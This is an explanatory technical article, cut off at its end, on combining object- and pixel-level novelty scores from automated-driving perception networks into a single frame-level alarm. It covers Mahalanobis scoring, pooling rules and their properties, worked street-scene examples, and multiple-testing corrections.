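# Combining per-object and per-pixel novelty scores into one alarm for a driving camera frame

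## From network features to an alarm about a whole frame

Automated vehicles recognise their surroundings with neural networks trained on labelled camera images. The labels cover a fixed list of classes, such as cars, people and traffic signs, but real streets also contain lost crates, stuffed toys and tree stumps. A network shown a tree stump on the road assigns it one of the listed classes and reports no error. Novelty detection, also known as out-of-distribution detection, addresses this by giving each object or pixel a novelty score, which is higher the less it resembles the training data. An object is known if the training data cover its class and appearance, and novel otherwise.

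One camera image, or frame, yields many novelty scores, but the vehicle often has to decide whether to raise an alarm about the frame as a whole. A pooling rule combines the scores into one frame score, which the system compares with a threshold. Two such rules, the maximum and the mean, can lead to opposite decisions about the same frame.

### What the networks output

An object detector draws boxes around things in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The class always comes from the detector's own list, whatever the box contains. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a giraffe that a detector labels as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, so a high confidence doesn't prove that an object is known.

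A semantic segmentation network predicts a probability for each class at every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A further calculation, described in *Better than Average* (2026), can give each pixel an uncertainty score, and the grid of these scores is the frame's score map. Segmentation fails on novel objects in much the same way as detection does. In *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, Angus, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) give the example of a network that labels two storage crates on a road almost entirely as road.

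### The Mahalanobis score

Before a network produces its output, it turns each region of the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The individual numbers have no predefined meaning, but regions with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Lee, Park and Kang take their vectors from the last stage of the detector's backbone, the part of the network before the layers that predict boxes and classes. They divide each object's box into a 7 by 7 grid and average the features across the cells, which gives 2,048 numbers per object. A segmentation network produces a separate vector for each position in the image.

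Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a way to turn such a vector into a novelty score without retraining the network. They run the training images through it and average the feature vectors of each class $c$, which gives a class mean $\mu_c$. Then they subtract from every training vector $z_i$ the mean of its own class $y_i$ and measure how the remainders spread and vary together. The result is one covariance matrix for all classes:

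$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The Mahalanobis score of a new vector $z$ is its squared distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by this covariance:

$$s(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

Lee and colleagues treat the negative of this value as a confidence, so the value itself is a novelty score.

Suppose that a feature vector has only two numbers. The training cars average (4, 4) and the training pedestrians (12, 4). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a difference $(x, y)$ from a class mean, the formula is then ⅔(x² − xy + y²). Two new objects, A at (6, 6) and B at (6, 2), are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 from the car mean. But A differs from it by (2, 2), which gives a score of 2.67, and B by (2, −2), which gives 8. Their scores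 relative to the pedestrian mean are higher, at 34.67 and 18.67, so the minimum for each object is its car score. B scores three times as high as A because its two numbers differ from the car mean in opposite directions, which the numbers of training cars seldom do.

If the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the shared covariance, the log-density at $z$ is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance. In the example, this model places about 26% of all cars farther out than A and about 2% farther out than B. The Mahalanobis score is therefore one case of a more general method, which fits any probability model to the training features and uses the negative log-density as the novelty score. Even with a perfect model of the training data, this score would not be as good as the likelihood ratio, which, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026)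 states, catches the largest share of novel inputs at every false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio also requires the density of novel inputs, which is unknown for objects that nobody has anticipated.

One practical reason to use the same covariance matrix for all classes, given in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), is that single classes usually have too few examples for a stable estimate. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues fit a separate matrix for each class, but they use only the 19 class outputs of a segmentation network and have up to a million training pixels per class.

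The Gaussian assumption is an approximation. According to *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the lengths of real feature vectors vary much more than the model allows, and scaling every vector to unit length improves the fit and the detection of novel inputs. Lee, Park and Kang adopt this step. They also convert the distance into a p-value, the share of ordinary reference scores at least as extreme as the observed one. They compare each box only with reference boxes that have a similar size and the same contact with the image border. A lower p-value means higher novelty, the reverse of a novelty score. The giraffe receives 0.002, and a real horse receives 0.92.

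### Many scores, one decision

The alarm is a single yes or no, but an ordinary street frame produces some tens of object scores and far more pixel scores. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) reports an average of 7.0 humans and 11.8 vehicles per image in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly German. The American driving dataset *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) has 10,000 validation videos with one annotated frame each. The detector of Lee, Park and Kang returned 206,339 boxes on those frames, or about 21 per frame. A Cityscapes frame measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, so its score map can hold 2,097,152 pixel scores.

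Some decisions can use individual scores, as when a planner steers around pixels scored as strange. Other decisions concern the whole frame or the whole vehicle. Angus and colleagues list proceeding with caution, handing control to a safety driver, and sending the tagged image to people for labelling. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm of this sort built into test vehicles. When the monitor finds an object outside the training data, it raises a flag, and the architecture switches to a simpler perception system that groups laser-scanner points and sorts the groups by fixed size rules. The flag also starts a recording for later retraining. If the vehicle cannot resolve a problem itself, a remote human operator receives an alert, and the last resort is a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop.

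The errors that matter most differ between these uses. A frame saved needlessly takes up storage and perhaps an annotator's time, which Cordts and colleagues report as more than an hour and a half for each finely labelled image. Failing to save a frame usually matters little, since the same object will often be in the next one. For braking, a missed obstacle is usually the worse error because it can mean a collision, although needless braking is also dangerous in traffic. Requests for the driver to take over fall between these two cases, because a driver who receives many needless requests may stop responding.

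*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) separates these effects into three measures: the safety that a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the system availability lost because of the monitor. *BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control passes between driver and automation, has the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms, although it does not test novelty detection. With one false alarm allowed per driving hour, the best model caught only 28% of the takeovers.

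Two example frames show why pooling is difficult. The alarm should sound for an empty road with a small crate on the asphalt, but not for a busy crossing with forty pedestrians, cyclists and cars, all of them familiar.

The crate covers very little of its frame. In the road-obstacle images of *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for segmenting unfamiliar objects, the average obstacle takes up 0.10% of the image. At Cityscapes resolution that is about 2,100 pixels, a patch of 46 by 46, so a high score there barely changes the average over all pixels. A maximum over the frame would keep that score. At the crossing, however, one odd-looking cyclist can determine the maximum for the whole frame, and this is more likely when there are forty familiar objects in view. Pixel scores are also noisy, and Angus and colleagues found high ones in shadows, on distant objects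 and along the boundaries between classes. If the detector draws no box around the crate, the crate has no object score, and no method of pooling object scores can fix that.

The crate is an example of sparse novelty, which raises one or a few scores in the frame. Fog is the usual example of dense novelty, which raises most scores a little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists fog or rain beyond what the designers anticipated as one cause of a shift away from the training data. A mean of the scores works much better for fog than for the crate.

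### Error rates for objects, pixels and frames

The most common measure of a novelty score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of novel cases the detector flags against the share of ordinary cases it flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. If four ordinary frames score 1, 2, 3 and 5 and three novel frames score 4, 6 and 7, then 11 of the 12 possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 92%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

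The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but less useful for setting up an alarm. It also doesn't account for how rare novelty is. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warns that the AUROC is not ideal when the two classes have very different base rates, as they do on the road. Suppose one frame in 1,000 contains something novel, and an alarm catches 95% of such frames but also sounds on 5% of the others. In 1,000 frames, it would give about 50 false alarms and about one correct one.

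FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats known images as positive, so the threshold keeps 95% of them and FPR95 is the share of novel images wrongly accepted as known. Lee, Park and Kang follow this convention. Their FPR95 of 24.35% on BDD100K, with novel objects from the photo collection MS-COCO, means that the test misses about a quarter of the novel objects when it flags 5% of the known ones. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) and Chan and colleagues treat novel cases as positive, so the threshold catches 95% of them and FPR95 is the share of ordinary cases wrongly flagged. Lower is better under both conventions, but two FPR95 values are comparable only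 under the same one, because the first convention measures missed novel cases and the second measures false alarms.

The per-frame false-alarm rate is what matters for an alarm about whole frames. It is the share of frames with nothing novel that still trigger the alarm. Its counterpart, the detection rate, is the share of frames with something novel that trigger it. Per-object or per-pixel error rates cannot be converted into these per-frame rates without knowing how the errors are distributed across frames.

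The best FPR95 that Chan and colleagues report on their road-obstacle images is 0.8%, meaning that a threshold that finds 95% of the obstacle pixels also flags one ordinary road pixel in 125. Because a frame contains so many road pixels, this averages about 6,600 false pixels per frame at Cityscapes resolution, against some 2,400 correct ones. In a set of frames without obstacles, the same pixel rate could mean that false pixels fill the whole road in one frame out of 125, or that they appear as small specks in every frame. If one flagged pixel is enough for an alarm, the per-frame false-alarm rate is 0.8% in the first case and 100% in the second.

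Object scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. A threshold that flags 5% of the 206,339 known boxes on BDD100K produces about 10,300 false flags, an average of about one per frame. Those flags could be concentrated in about 500 frames or spread over nearly all 10,000, and a frame with more objects has more chances of containing a false flag. Lee, Park and Kang apply their 5% level to each box and leave controlling errors across all the boxes in an image to future work.

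Researchers in pedestrian detection ran into this problem years earlier. Many detectors classified small windows cut from an image, and most authors compared them by their error rate per window. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2009), in *Pedestrian Detection*, tested such detectors on the full images of a standard dataset and found that the ranking changed. This was partly because per-window tests leave out steps such as merging overlapping detections. Two of the detectors had also exploited artefacts at the window edges. Similarly, the novelty score that performs best per object or per pixel may not perform best once a pooling rule has turned it into a frame alarm.

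## The pooling rules, their properties and a worked street scene

### Adding, averaging and selecting scores

Let a frame have $n$ novelty scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, one for each object or each pixel. Three pooling rules need no other information:

$$f_{\text{max}}=\max_i s_i,\qquad f_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i,\qquad f_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

The maximum rule uses only the highest score. In *StructCore*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe it as the standard rule in a large family of industrial inspection systems, which accept or reject a product from a photograph. They object that a single spurious peak can cause a flawless product to be rejected.

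The sum and the mean use every score. They rank pixel score maps in the same order, because all frames from one camera have the same number of pixels, but they can rank frames differently on object scores, because the number of objects varies. The sum also grows with the size of the high-scoring region. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) found that summed uncertainty tracked nodule size in CT scans cropped around a single lung nodule, and therefore used the sum only for street scenes.

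The top-k mean lies between the maximum and the mean. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots\ge s_{(n)}$, it is

$$f_{\text{top-}k}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{(j)}$$

Setting $k=1$ gives the maximum and $k=n$ the mean. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose this rule for factory inspection in *MSFlow* because they considered the maximum too sensitive to noise and the mean too insensitive to small defects. The number $k$ can be fixed or set as a share of the map. Chae and colleagues use 1% of the map, rounded down, with a minimum of one score. One variant in *Better than Average* sets $k$ for each image to the number of pixels that the network assigns to the foreground.

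The above-threshold average fixes a level $T$ instead of a number of pixels. It averages all scores higher than $T$ and returns zero if there are none:

$$f_{T}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i>T}s_i}{\#\{i:\,s_i>T\}}$$

None of these rules depends on where the scores lie in the image. The patch maximum does. It moves a window $W$ of $w$ by $w$ pixels across the score map, averages the scores at every position and keeps the highest average:

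$$f_{\text{patch}}=\max_{W}\frac{1}{w^2}\sum_{i\in W}s_i$$

Kahl and colleagues use a 10-by-10-pixel window and add the scores instead of averaging them, which leaves the ranking of frames unchanged. Chae and colleagues blur the score map before taking its maximum. Each value in the blurred map is a weighted average of the scores around it, so their rule is in effect a patch maximum with a soft-edged window.

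The pixel labels of a segmentation network also allow averages by class. Let $A_c$ be the number of pixels assigned to class $c$ and $\alpha_c$ their average score. A weighted class average over $K$ classes is

$$f_{\text{class}}=\sum_{c=1}^{K}w_c\,\alpha_c,\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{K}w_c=1$$

The class-balanced mean gives every class the weight $1/K$. The area-weighted mean gives class $c$ the weight $w_c=A_c/\sum_{c'}A_{c'}$. *Better than Average* leaves the background class out of both. The areas in the area-weighted mean cancel, so it equals the ordinary mean over all pixels outside the background, or over the whole frame if no class counts as background. In the class-balanced mean, a class that covers 500 pixels has as much influence as one that covers 500,000.

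The same idea works for detected objects. If object $j$ has score $s_j$ and covers $a_j$ pixels, the frame's area-weighted mean object score is $\sum_j a_j s_j/\sum_j a_j$.

### Smooth paths from the mean to the maximum

The top-k mean moves from the mean to the maximum in whole steps. Two other formulas do so continuously, and Bieder, Sandkühler and Cattin (2021), in *Comparison of Methods Generalizing Max- and Average-Pooling*, set them side by side. The first is the averaged p-norm:

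$$f_{p}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean equals the ordinary mean at $p=1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows, because the largest score dominates the sum when scores are raised to a high power. Three scores of 1 and one of 10 give 3.25 at $p=1$, 5.07 at $p=2$ and 7.07 at $p=4$. Bieder and colleagues point out that the formula connects the mean and the maximum only if no score is negative. Mahalanobis scores are never negative, but a negative log-density can fall below zero.

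The second formula is log-sum-exp, with a temperature $t$ above zero:

$$f_{\text{LSE}}=t\,\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{s_i/t}$$

The log-sum-exp of $n$ scores at temperature $t$ always lies between their maximum and the maximum plus $t\log n$. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives this bound. The value therefore approaches the maximum as the temperature falls. It does not approach the mean at high temperatures, because it grows with the number of scores. If all $n$ scores equal $a$, it returns $a+t\log n$. At $t=1$, a Cityscapes frame in which every pixel scores 1 would get 15.56.

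Dividing the sum by $n$ inside the logarithm removes this effect. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, show that the divided form approaches the maximum as $t$ goes to zero and the mean as $t$ goes to infinity. It never exceeds the maximum, and it returns $a$ when all scores equal $a$. At $t=1$, the three scores of 1 and one of 10 give 10.0004 without the division and 8.61 with it.

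The divided form was an early choice for turning pixel scores into one image score. *From Image-level to Pixel-level Labeling with Convolutional Networks* (2014) used it to train a segmentation network from labels that apply only to whole images. Lowe and colleagues justify log-sum-exp by showing that, if each score is an unnormalised log-probability that a feature is present at one location, log-sum-exp gives the unnormalised log-probability that it is present at any location. This derivation does not apply to a Mahalanobis score, which is a distance, so using log-sum-exp there is only a convenient compromise.

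Bieder and colleagues propose a third option, an average that weights each score $s_i$ in proportion to $e^{\tau s_i}$. It gives the mean at $\tau=0$ and approaches the maximum as $\tau$ grows, but raising a score can lower the result. At $\tau=1$, the scores 1 and 10 give 9.999. Raising the lower score to 5 reduces the result to 9.967, because the lower score gains weight and pulls the average down.

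The intermediate setting can also come from training. Ordinal pooling, another method that Bieder and colleagues tested, sorts the scores and learns a weight for each rank. The maximum, the mean and the top-k mean are special cases with weights fixed in advance. In their image classifier, neither ordinal pooling nor any of the other methods did significantly better than the maximum or mean. But those rules combined four neighbouring values at a time inside the network, while a frame alarm has to combine up to two million, which leaves far more room for the rules to differ.

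### Four formal properties

The supplement to *Better than Average* compares the simple rules by four properties, namely monotonicity, proportion invariance, locality and freedom from parameters.

A rule $f$ is monotonic if raising scores can never lower the result. Formally, $f(U)\le f(V)$ for any two score maps with $u_i\le v_i$ at every pixel $i$. The mean is monotonic because each term in the sum for $V$ is at least as large as the matching term for $U$. The same argument applies to every window in the patch maximum, so the highest window average cannot fall either.

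The top-k mean is also monotonic. Let $u_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th highest score in $U$. The $j$ pixels with the highest scores in $U$ all score at least $u_{(j)}$ in $V$, so the $j$-th highest score in $V$ is at least $u_{(j)}$. This holds for every $j$ up to $k$, so the average of the top $k$ cannot fall. Class averages are monotonic if every pixel keeps its class. On the road this condition often fails, because fog that raises the scores may also change the labels.

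The above-threshold average is not monotonic. The supplement shows this with a map of 3 by 3 pixels and a threshold of 0.7, where raising every pixel's score by 0.1 lowers the result. For example, if one pixel scores 0.9 and the other eight score 0.65, only the first exceeds the threshold, so the average is 0.9. Adding 0.1 raises the scores to 1.0 and 0.75, so all nine pixels count and the average drops to 0.78.

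Some sensible averages are not monotonic either. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, note that in image processing a single pixel above its neighbours may be noise, and that a good summary need not rise with it. They propose requiring only that adding the same amount to every input does not lower the output. The mode, or most frequent value, meets this requirement although it is not monotonic. For example, the mode of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 is 3. Raising only the two 1s to 2 lowers the mode to 2, but adding 1 to all seven original values raises it to 4.

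The above-threshold average fails even the weaker test, since the counterexample raises every pixel equally. This is a serious defect in an alarm that should respond to dense novelty, because a light fog could lift much of the road just over the threshold and so lower the frame score. In the benchmarks of *Better than Average*, this rule ranked last on average at detecting novel images.

A pooling rule is proportion invariant if its result does not depend on how much of the map is ordinary background and how much is regions of interest. The definition uses idealised maps, with scores near 0 in the background and near 1 in the regions of interest. The mean fails because on such a map it roughly equals the share of high-scoring pixels, so cropping the sky out of a frame would raise it even though nothing on the road had changed. A top-k mean with $k$ as a percentage fails when the high-scoring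 region is smaller than $k$, because the average then includes low scores. Setting $k$ to a fixed number of pixels at least makes the result independent of such cropping.

The above-threshold average is proportion invariant if $T$ is above the background scores. The supplement also describes the patch maximum as invariant, since extra background doesn't affect the highest-scoring window. That argument assumes the high-scoring region can fill a whole window, which a small object may not do. Class averages are invariant only if they leave out the background and the high scores are in the other classes.

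A rule is local if its result depends only on the scores in one small region. The patch maximum is local, while the mean, the top-k mean and the above-threshold average can use pixels from anywhere in the frame. A local rule also shows where the suspicious region is, which helps a remote operator or an annotator.

A pooling rule is parameter-free if it has nothing to tune. This is true of the mean and of the class-balanced and area-weighted means, whose weights follow from their definitions. The other rules need a $k$, a $T$ or a window size. The maximum does not appear separately in the supplement's comparison, but its properties follow from those of a patch maximum with a window of one pixel.

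| Rule | Monotonic | Proportion invariant | Local | Free of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | no | no | yes |
| Maximum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-k mean | yes | no | no | no |
| Above-threshold average | no | yes | no | no |
| Patch maximum | yes | yes, if the object fills the window | yes | no |
| Class-balanced or area-weighted mean | yes, for fixed labels | only without the background | no | yes |

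The maximum has all four properties, but a single faulty pixel can set off an alarm based on it. None of the properties covers resistance to noise, so they are not enough to choose a pooling rule.

### A small object against clusters of ordinary high scores

Two invented frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels show how far the rules can disagree. In frame A, each pixel of a novel 40 by 40 pixel object scores 10, and every other pixel scores 1. Frame B contains nothing novel, but 5% of its pixels score 4, in clusters larger than 40 by 40 pixels, as shadows or distant buildings might. One pixel inside a cluster scores 12, and all remaining pixels score 1.

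An alarm can sound for frame A but not for frame B only if A has the higher frame score. The last column of the table shows frame A again with the object reduced to 20 by 20 pixels.

| Rule | Frame A | Frame B | Frame A, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.007 | 1.15 | 1.002 |
| Top 1% | 1.69 | 4.0 | 1.17 |
| Top 0.05% | 10 | 4.01 | 4.44 |
| Maximum | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Patch maximum, 40 by 40 | 10 | 4.005 | 3.25 |

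The mean ranks the frames in the wrong order. The object covers only 0.08% of A, so its 9 extra points per pixel add just 0.007 to the mean, while the clusters in B score much lower but cover 66 times the area. The maximum also gets the order wrong, because the stray pixel outweighs all 1,600 pixels of the object.

The top 1% of a frame is 20,971 pixels. In A, 1,600 of these belong to the object and the other 19,371 are ordinary pixels. In B, they all come from the clusters. The top 0.05% is only 1,048 pixels. In A, these all belong to the object, while in B the stray pixel raises their average by less than 0.01. The 40 by 40 window fits exactly over the object in A and similarly dilutes the stray pixel in B.

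The above-threshold average ranks A and B differently depending on whether $T$ lies above or below the clusters. With $T=3$, A scores 10 and B scores 4.0. With $T=5$, only the stray pixel counts in B, so B scores 12 and A scores 10. Kahl and colleagues left this rule out of their street-scene tests because their way of choosing the threshold depends on the foreground object's size.

The smooth rules put A first over a middle range of their parameters. The averaged p-norm does so for whole-number exponents from $p=5$ to $p=40$. Below that range the large clusters dominate, and above it the stray pixel does. The divided log-sum-exp gives 2.97 for A and 1.68 for B at a temperature of 1, and it keeps this order at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.4. This range depends on the units of the scores, so if every score were ten times as high, the temperature would also have to be ten times as high. The p-norm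 would still work with the same exponents.

Class averages have another problem. A novel object always receives a wrong label, and the effect of its scores on the class-balanced mean depends heavily on which label that is. If the network labels the object in A as road, and road covers 700,000 pixels in total, the average for road is 1.02. With the other 18 classes at 1, the class-balanced mean is 1.001. If the network instead labels the object as a traffic sign, in a frame with only 2,400 other sign pixels, the average for signs is 4.6 and the class-balanced mean is 1.19.

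### Matching k or the window to the object

The patch maximum fails if the object shrinks to 20 by 20 pixels. The highest-scoring window then contains 400 pixels that score 10 and 1,200 that score 1, so its average is 3.25, below the 4.005 of frame B. The object would shrink this much if the vehicle were twice as far away, since doubling the distance halves the object's width and height in the image. The window size therefore also limits the distance from which the alarm can work.

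The top 0.05% still ranks the smaller object correctly, at 4.44 against 4.01, although its $k$ of 1,048 is more than twice the object's 400 pixels. A short calculation shows why. Let the object cover $a$ pixels with score $h$, and let the rest of its frame score $b$. For any $k$ of at least $a$, the top-k mean is

$$b+(h-b)\,\frac{a}{k}$$

A frame without novelty but with more than $k$ ordinary pixels at a level $m$ gets a top-k mean of about $m$. The frame with the object therefore ranks higher only if

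$$k<a\,\frac{h-b}{m-b}$$

In the example, the fraction is 9 divided by 3, so $k$ can be at most about three times the object's area. The 40 by 40 window has four times as many pixels as the small object, so it exceeds this limit.

That margin depends on how high the object scores. If the small object scored 5 instead of 10, the limit would drop to 533 pixels and the mean of the top 0.05% would be 2.53, well below frame B's. Nobody knows in advance how high an unfamiliar object will score, so the safe choice is a $k$ no larger than the smallest object the alarm must catch. The top-k mean is then at least the object's own score, however low the background scores are.

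For the patch maximum, the object must also be wide and high enough to contain the window. A pole lying across the road might cover 400 by 4 pixels, the same area as the original object. If all its pixels score 10, the top 0.05% still gives 10. But a 40 by 40 window can contain only 160 of the pole's pixels, so the window's average is 1.9.

A very small $k$ or window has the same weakness as the maximum. If frame B has 100 stray pixels at 12 instead of one, $k$ must be at least 134 for the top-k mean to score B below 10. The patch maximum works better if those pixels lie far apart, because each window then contains at most one of them. The 10 by 10 window of Kahl and colleagues would score B at only 4.08 and either size of square object at 10. But if the stray pixels form a 9 by 9 speck, the same window gives B a score of 10.48, and B ranks first again. A 40 by 40 window reduces that score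 to 4.41.

These limits make it risky to copy a setting from another application. In the factory images of Zhou and colleagues, defects range from a few pixels to nearly half the image, and $k$ worked best at 2% or 3% of the map. At Cityscapes resolution, 3% is about 62,900 pixels, or 30 times the area of the average obstacle in SegmentMeIfYouCan. With that setting, frame A, which contains the 40 by 40 object, would score 1.23, and frame B would score 4.0.

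### A novel object among known objects

Object scores avoid part of this problem, since a detector gives each object one score, whether it is a small crate or a large lorry. The number of objects then matters instead, as two more invented frames illustrate. Frame C contains 20 known objects that each score 1 and together cover 400,000 pixels, plus one novel object that scores 10 and covers 1,600 pixels. Frame D is a busier street with 40 known objects that each score 1.

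| Rule | Frame C | Frame D |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 40 |
| Mean | 1.43 | 1 |
| Area-weighted mean | 1.036 | 1 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 |

The sum ranks the harmless frame higher because 20 additional known objects contribute more than one novel object. The sum also depends on where the scale's zero point lies. Subtracting 1 from every score, so that a typical known object scores zero, would change the sums to 9 for C and 0 for D. Mahalanobis scores don't have their zero point there, since even a typical known object lies some distance from its class mean. Log-sum-exp without division also grows with the number of objects, but only logarithmically. At a temperature of 1, it gives 10.002 for C and 4.69 for D.

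The area-weighted mean ranks C first by a very small margin, because the novel object makes up only 0.4% of the total area and gets 0.4% of the weight. If the known objects in D scored 1.04 instead of 1, D would rank above C, and ordinary variation between scenes could easily be that large. Weighting by area makes sense if large objects matter more or have more reliable scores, but it gives a small obstacle almost no influence on the result.

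The plain mean leaves a wider margin, and the maximum leaves the widest, as long as all known objects score alike. Suppose instead that one of the 40 objects in D is an unusual but known cyclist with a score of 12. The maximum now ranks D first, by 12 to 10, and so does the average of the three highest scores, by 4.67 to 4. The mean still correctly ranks C first, by 1.43 to 1.28, but only because C is less crowded. With 40 known objects around the novel one instead of 20, the mean of C would fall to 1.22, and D would rank first under this rule as well.

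## Probability theory: false alarms and missed objects as the number of scores grows

In the last example, taking the maximum score ranked a harmless frame first because of one unusual but known cyclist. If the scores in a frame are independent, we can easily calculate the probability that at least one known object scores that high.

Let $a$ be the per-object error, the probability that a known object scores above the threshold. One object stays below it with probability $1-a$, and $n$ independent objects all stay below it with probability $(1-a)^n$. An alarm based on the maximum sounds in all other cases, so its per-frame false-alarm rate is

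$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With a per-object error of 5%, the alarm sounds on 23% of frames with 5 known objects, 64% with 20 and 87% with 40. Lee, Park and Kang's detector returned an average of 21 boxes on BDD100K, which gives a rate of 66%.

A score that is rare for a single object can still appear often in frames with many objects. In the Mahalanobis example with two features, about 2% of cars lie farther from the class mean than object B. A street with 20 cars has a 31% chance of containing at least one such car.

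The formula also works in reverse. To keep the per-frame rate at $\alpha$, the per-object error must be

$$a=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

For a 1% false-alarm rate per frame with 20 objects, the rate per object is about 0.05%, or one known object in 2,000, which is a hundred times stricter than the 5% level.

### Thresholds that depend on the object count

Statisticians call this formula the Šidák correction. The Bonferroni correction uses the simpler level $\alpha/n$, which is exactly 0.05% in the example. The two are almost equal for small $\alpha$. Šidák's formula is exact for independent scores, while Bonferroni's is valid however the scores depend on each other, because the probability of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate probabilities.

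The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by $n$ and compares the result with $\alpha$. The p-value of 0.002 that Lee, Park and Kang report for the giraffe becomes 0.042 in a frame with 21 boxes, which is still significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The table gives the thresholds that keep the maximum score's false-alarm rate at 1% per frame. The third column is for scores that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for known objects. The last column is for the Mahalanobis score with two features, which exceeds a value $s$ with probability $e^{-s/2}$ under the Gaussian model.

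| Scores in the frame | Per-score error | Gaussian threshold | Mahalanobis threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20% | 2.88 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 0.050% | 3.29 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 0.025% | 3.48 | 16.6 |
| 2,097,152 (all pixels) | 0.00000048% | 5.74 | 38.3 |

The Gaussian threshold rises slowly, growing as $\sqrt{2\log n}$ for large $n$ (Donoho and Jin, 2004, *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*). A system that used a threshold of 3.29 for any number of objects would have a false-alarm rate of 0.25% with 5 objects and 2% with 40.

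Whether this matters depends on where novel objects appear. Suppose frames with $n$ objects contain a novel one with probability $\pi_n$, and its score is Gaussian with mean $\delta$. Lowering the threshold $t$ slightly then adds detections and false alarms in a ratio proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_n}{n}\,e^{\delta t}$$

as long as false alarms are rare. To catch the most novel objects for a given total number of false alarms, the ratio must be the same at every object count. If a novel object is equally likely in quiet and busy frames, $\pi_n$ is constant and $t$ must rise with $n$. For $\delta=4$, it should be 0.52 higher with 40 objects than with 5, close to the 0.60 in the table. But if every detected object is equally likely to be novel, $\pi_n$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the best threshold is the same for all frames. Lost cargo can lie on an empty road as easily as on a busy one,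 so for road debris the first case seems more realistic.

Strict levels also require many reference scores. With $N$ of them, a common formula gives what statisticians call the conformal p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{reference scores at least as high}\}}{N+1}$$

A p-value computed from $N$ reference scores can never be smaller than $1/(N+1)$. A Bonferroni level of 0.05% therefore needs at least 1,999 reference scores, and a 1% false-alarm rate over all the pixels of a Cityscapes frame would need about 210 million.

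A formula for the tail of the distribution avoids this. *A contrario* detection, a method from image analysis, multiplies the number of tests by the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one, which gives the expected number of false alarms per image. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) does this for the Mahalanobis distance at each pixel, using the chi-squared distribution that the distance follows if the features are Gaussian. Its successor, *A Contrario multi-scale anomaly detection method for industrial quality inspection* (2022), sets the threshold at one expected false alarm. If pixels are independent, 63% of ordinary images will then have at least one false alarm, so a 1% per-frame rate needs a threshold of 0.01. At that threshold, the chi-squared formula must be accurate for events with a probability of about one in 210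 million, which is doubtful because the formula relies on a Gaussian approximation.

### How correlation changes the false-alarm rate

Scores in one frame are rarely independent, because all objects share the same camera, light and weather. If all 20 scores were perfectly correlated, the frame would effectively have one score, and a 5% error rate per object would give a 5% error rate per frame. For Gaussian scores with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, numerical integration gives a per-frame rate of 34%, about half the 64% for independent scores.

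Positive correlation between scores makes the Šidák and Bonferroni thresholds for the maximum score somewhat too strict, which lowers the false-alarm rate but also causes some missed detections. The effect is small at a 1% target. With 20 objects and a correlation of 0.5, the actual false-alarm rate is about 0.8%.

### One strong score or many weak ones

The rules should be compared on missed objects as well as false alarms. In this example, a frame has 20 objects whose scores are independent standard Gaussians when nothing is novel, and each rule has a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate per frame.

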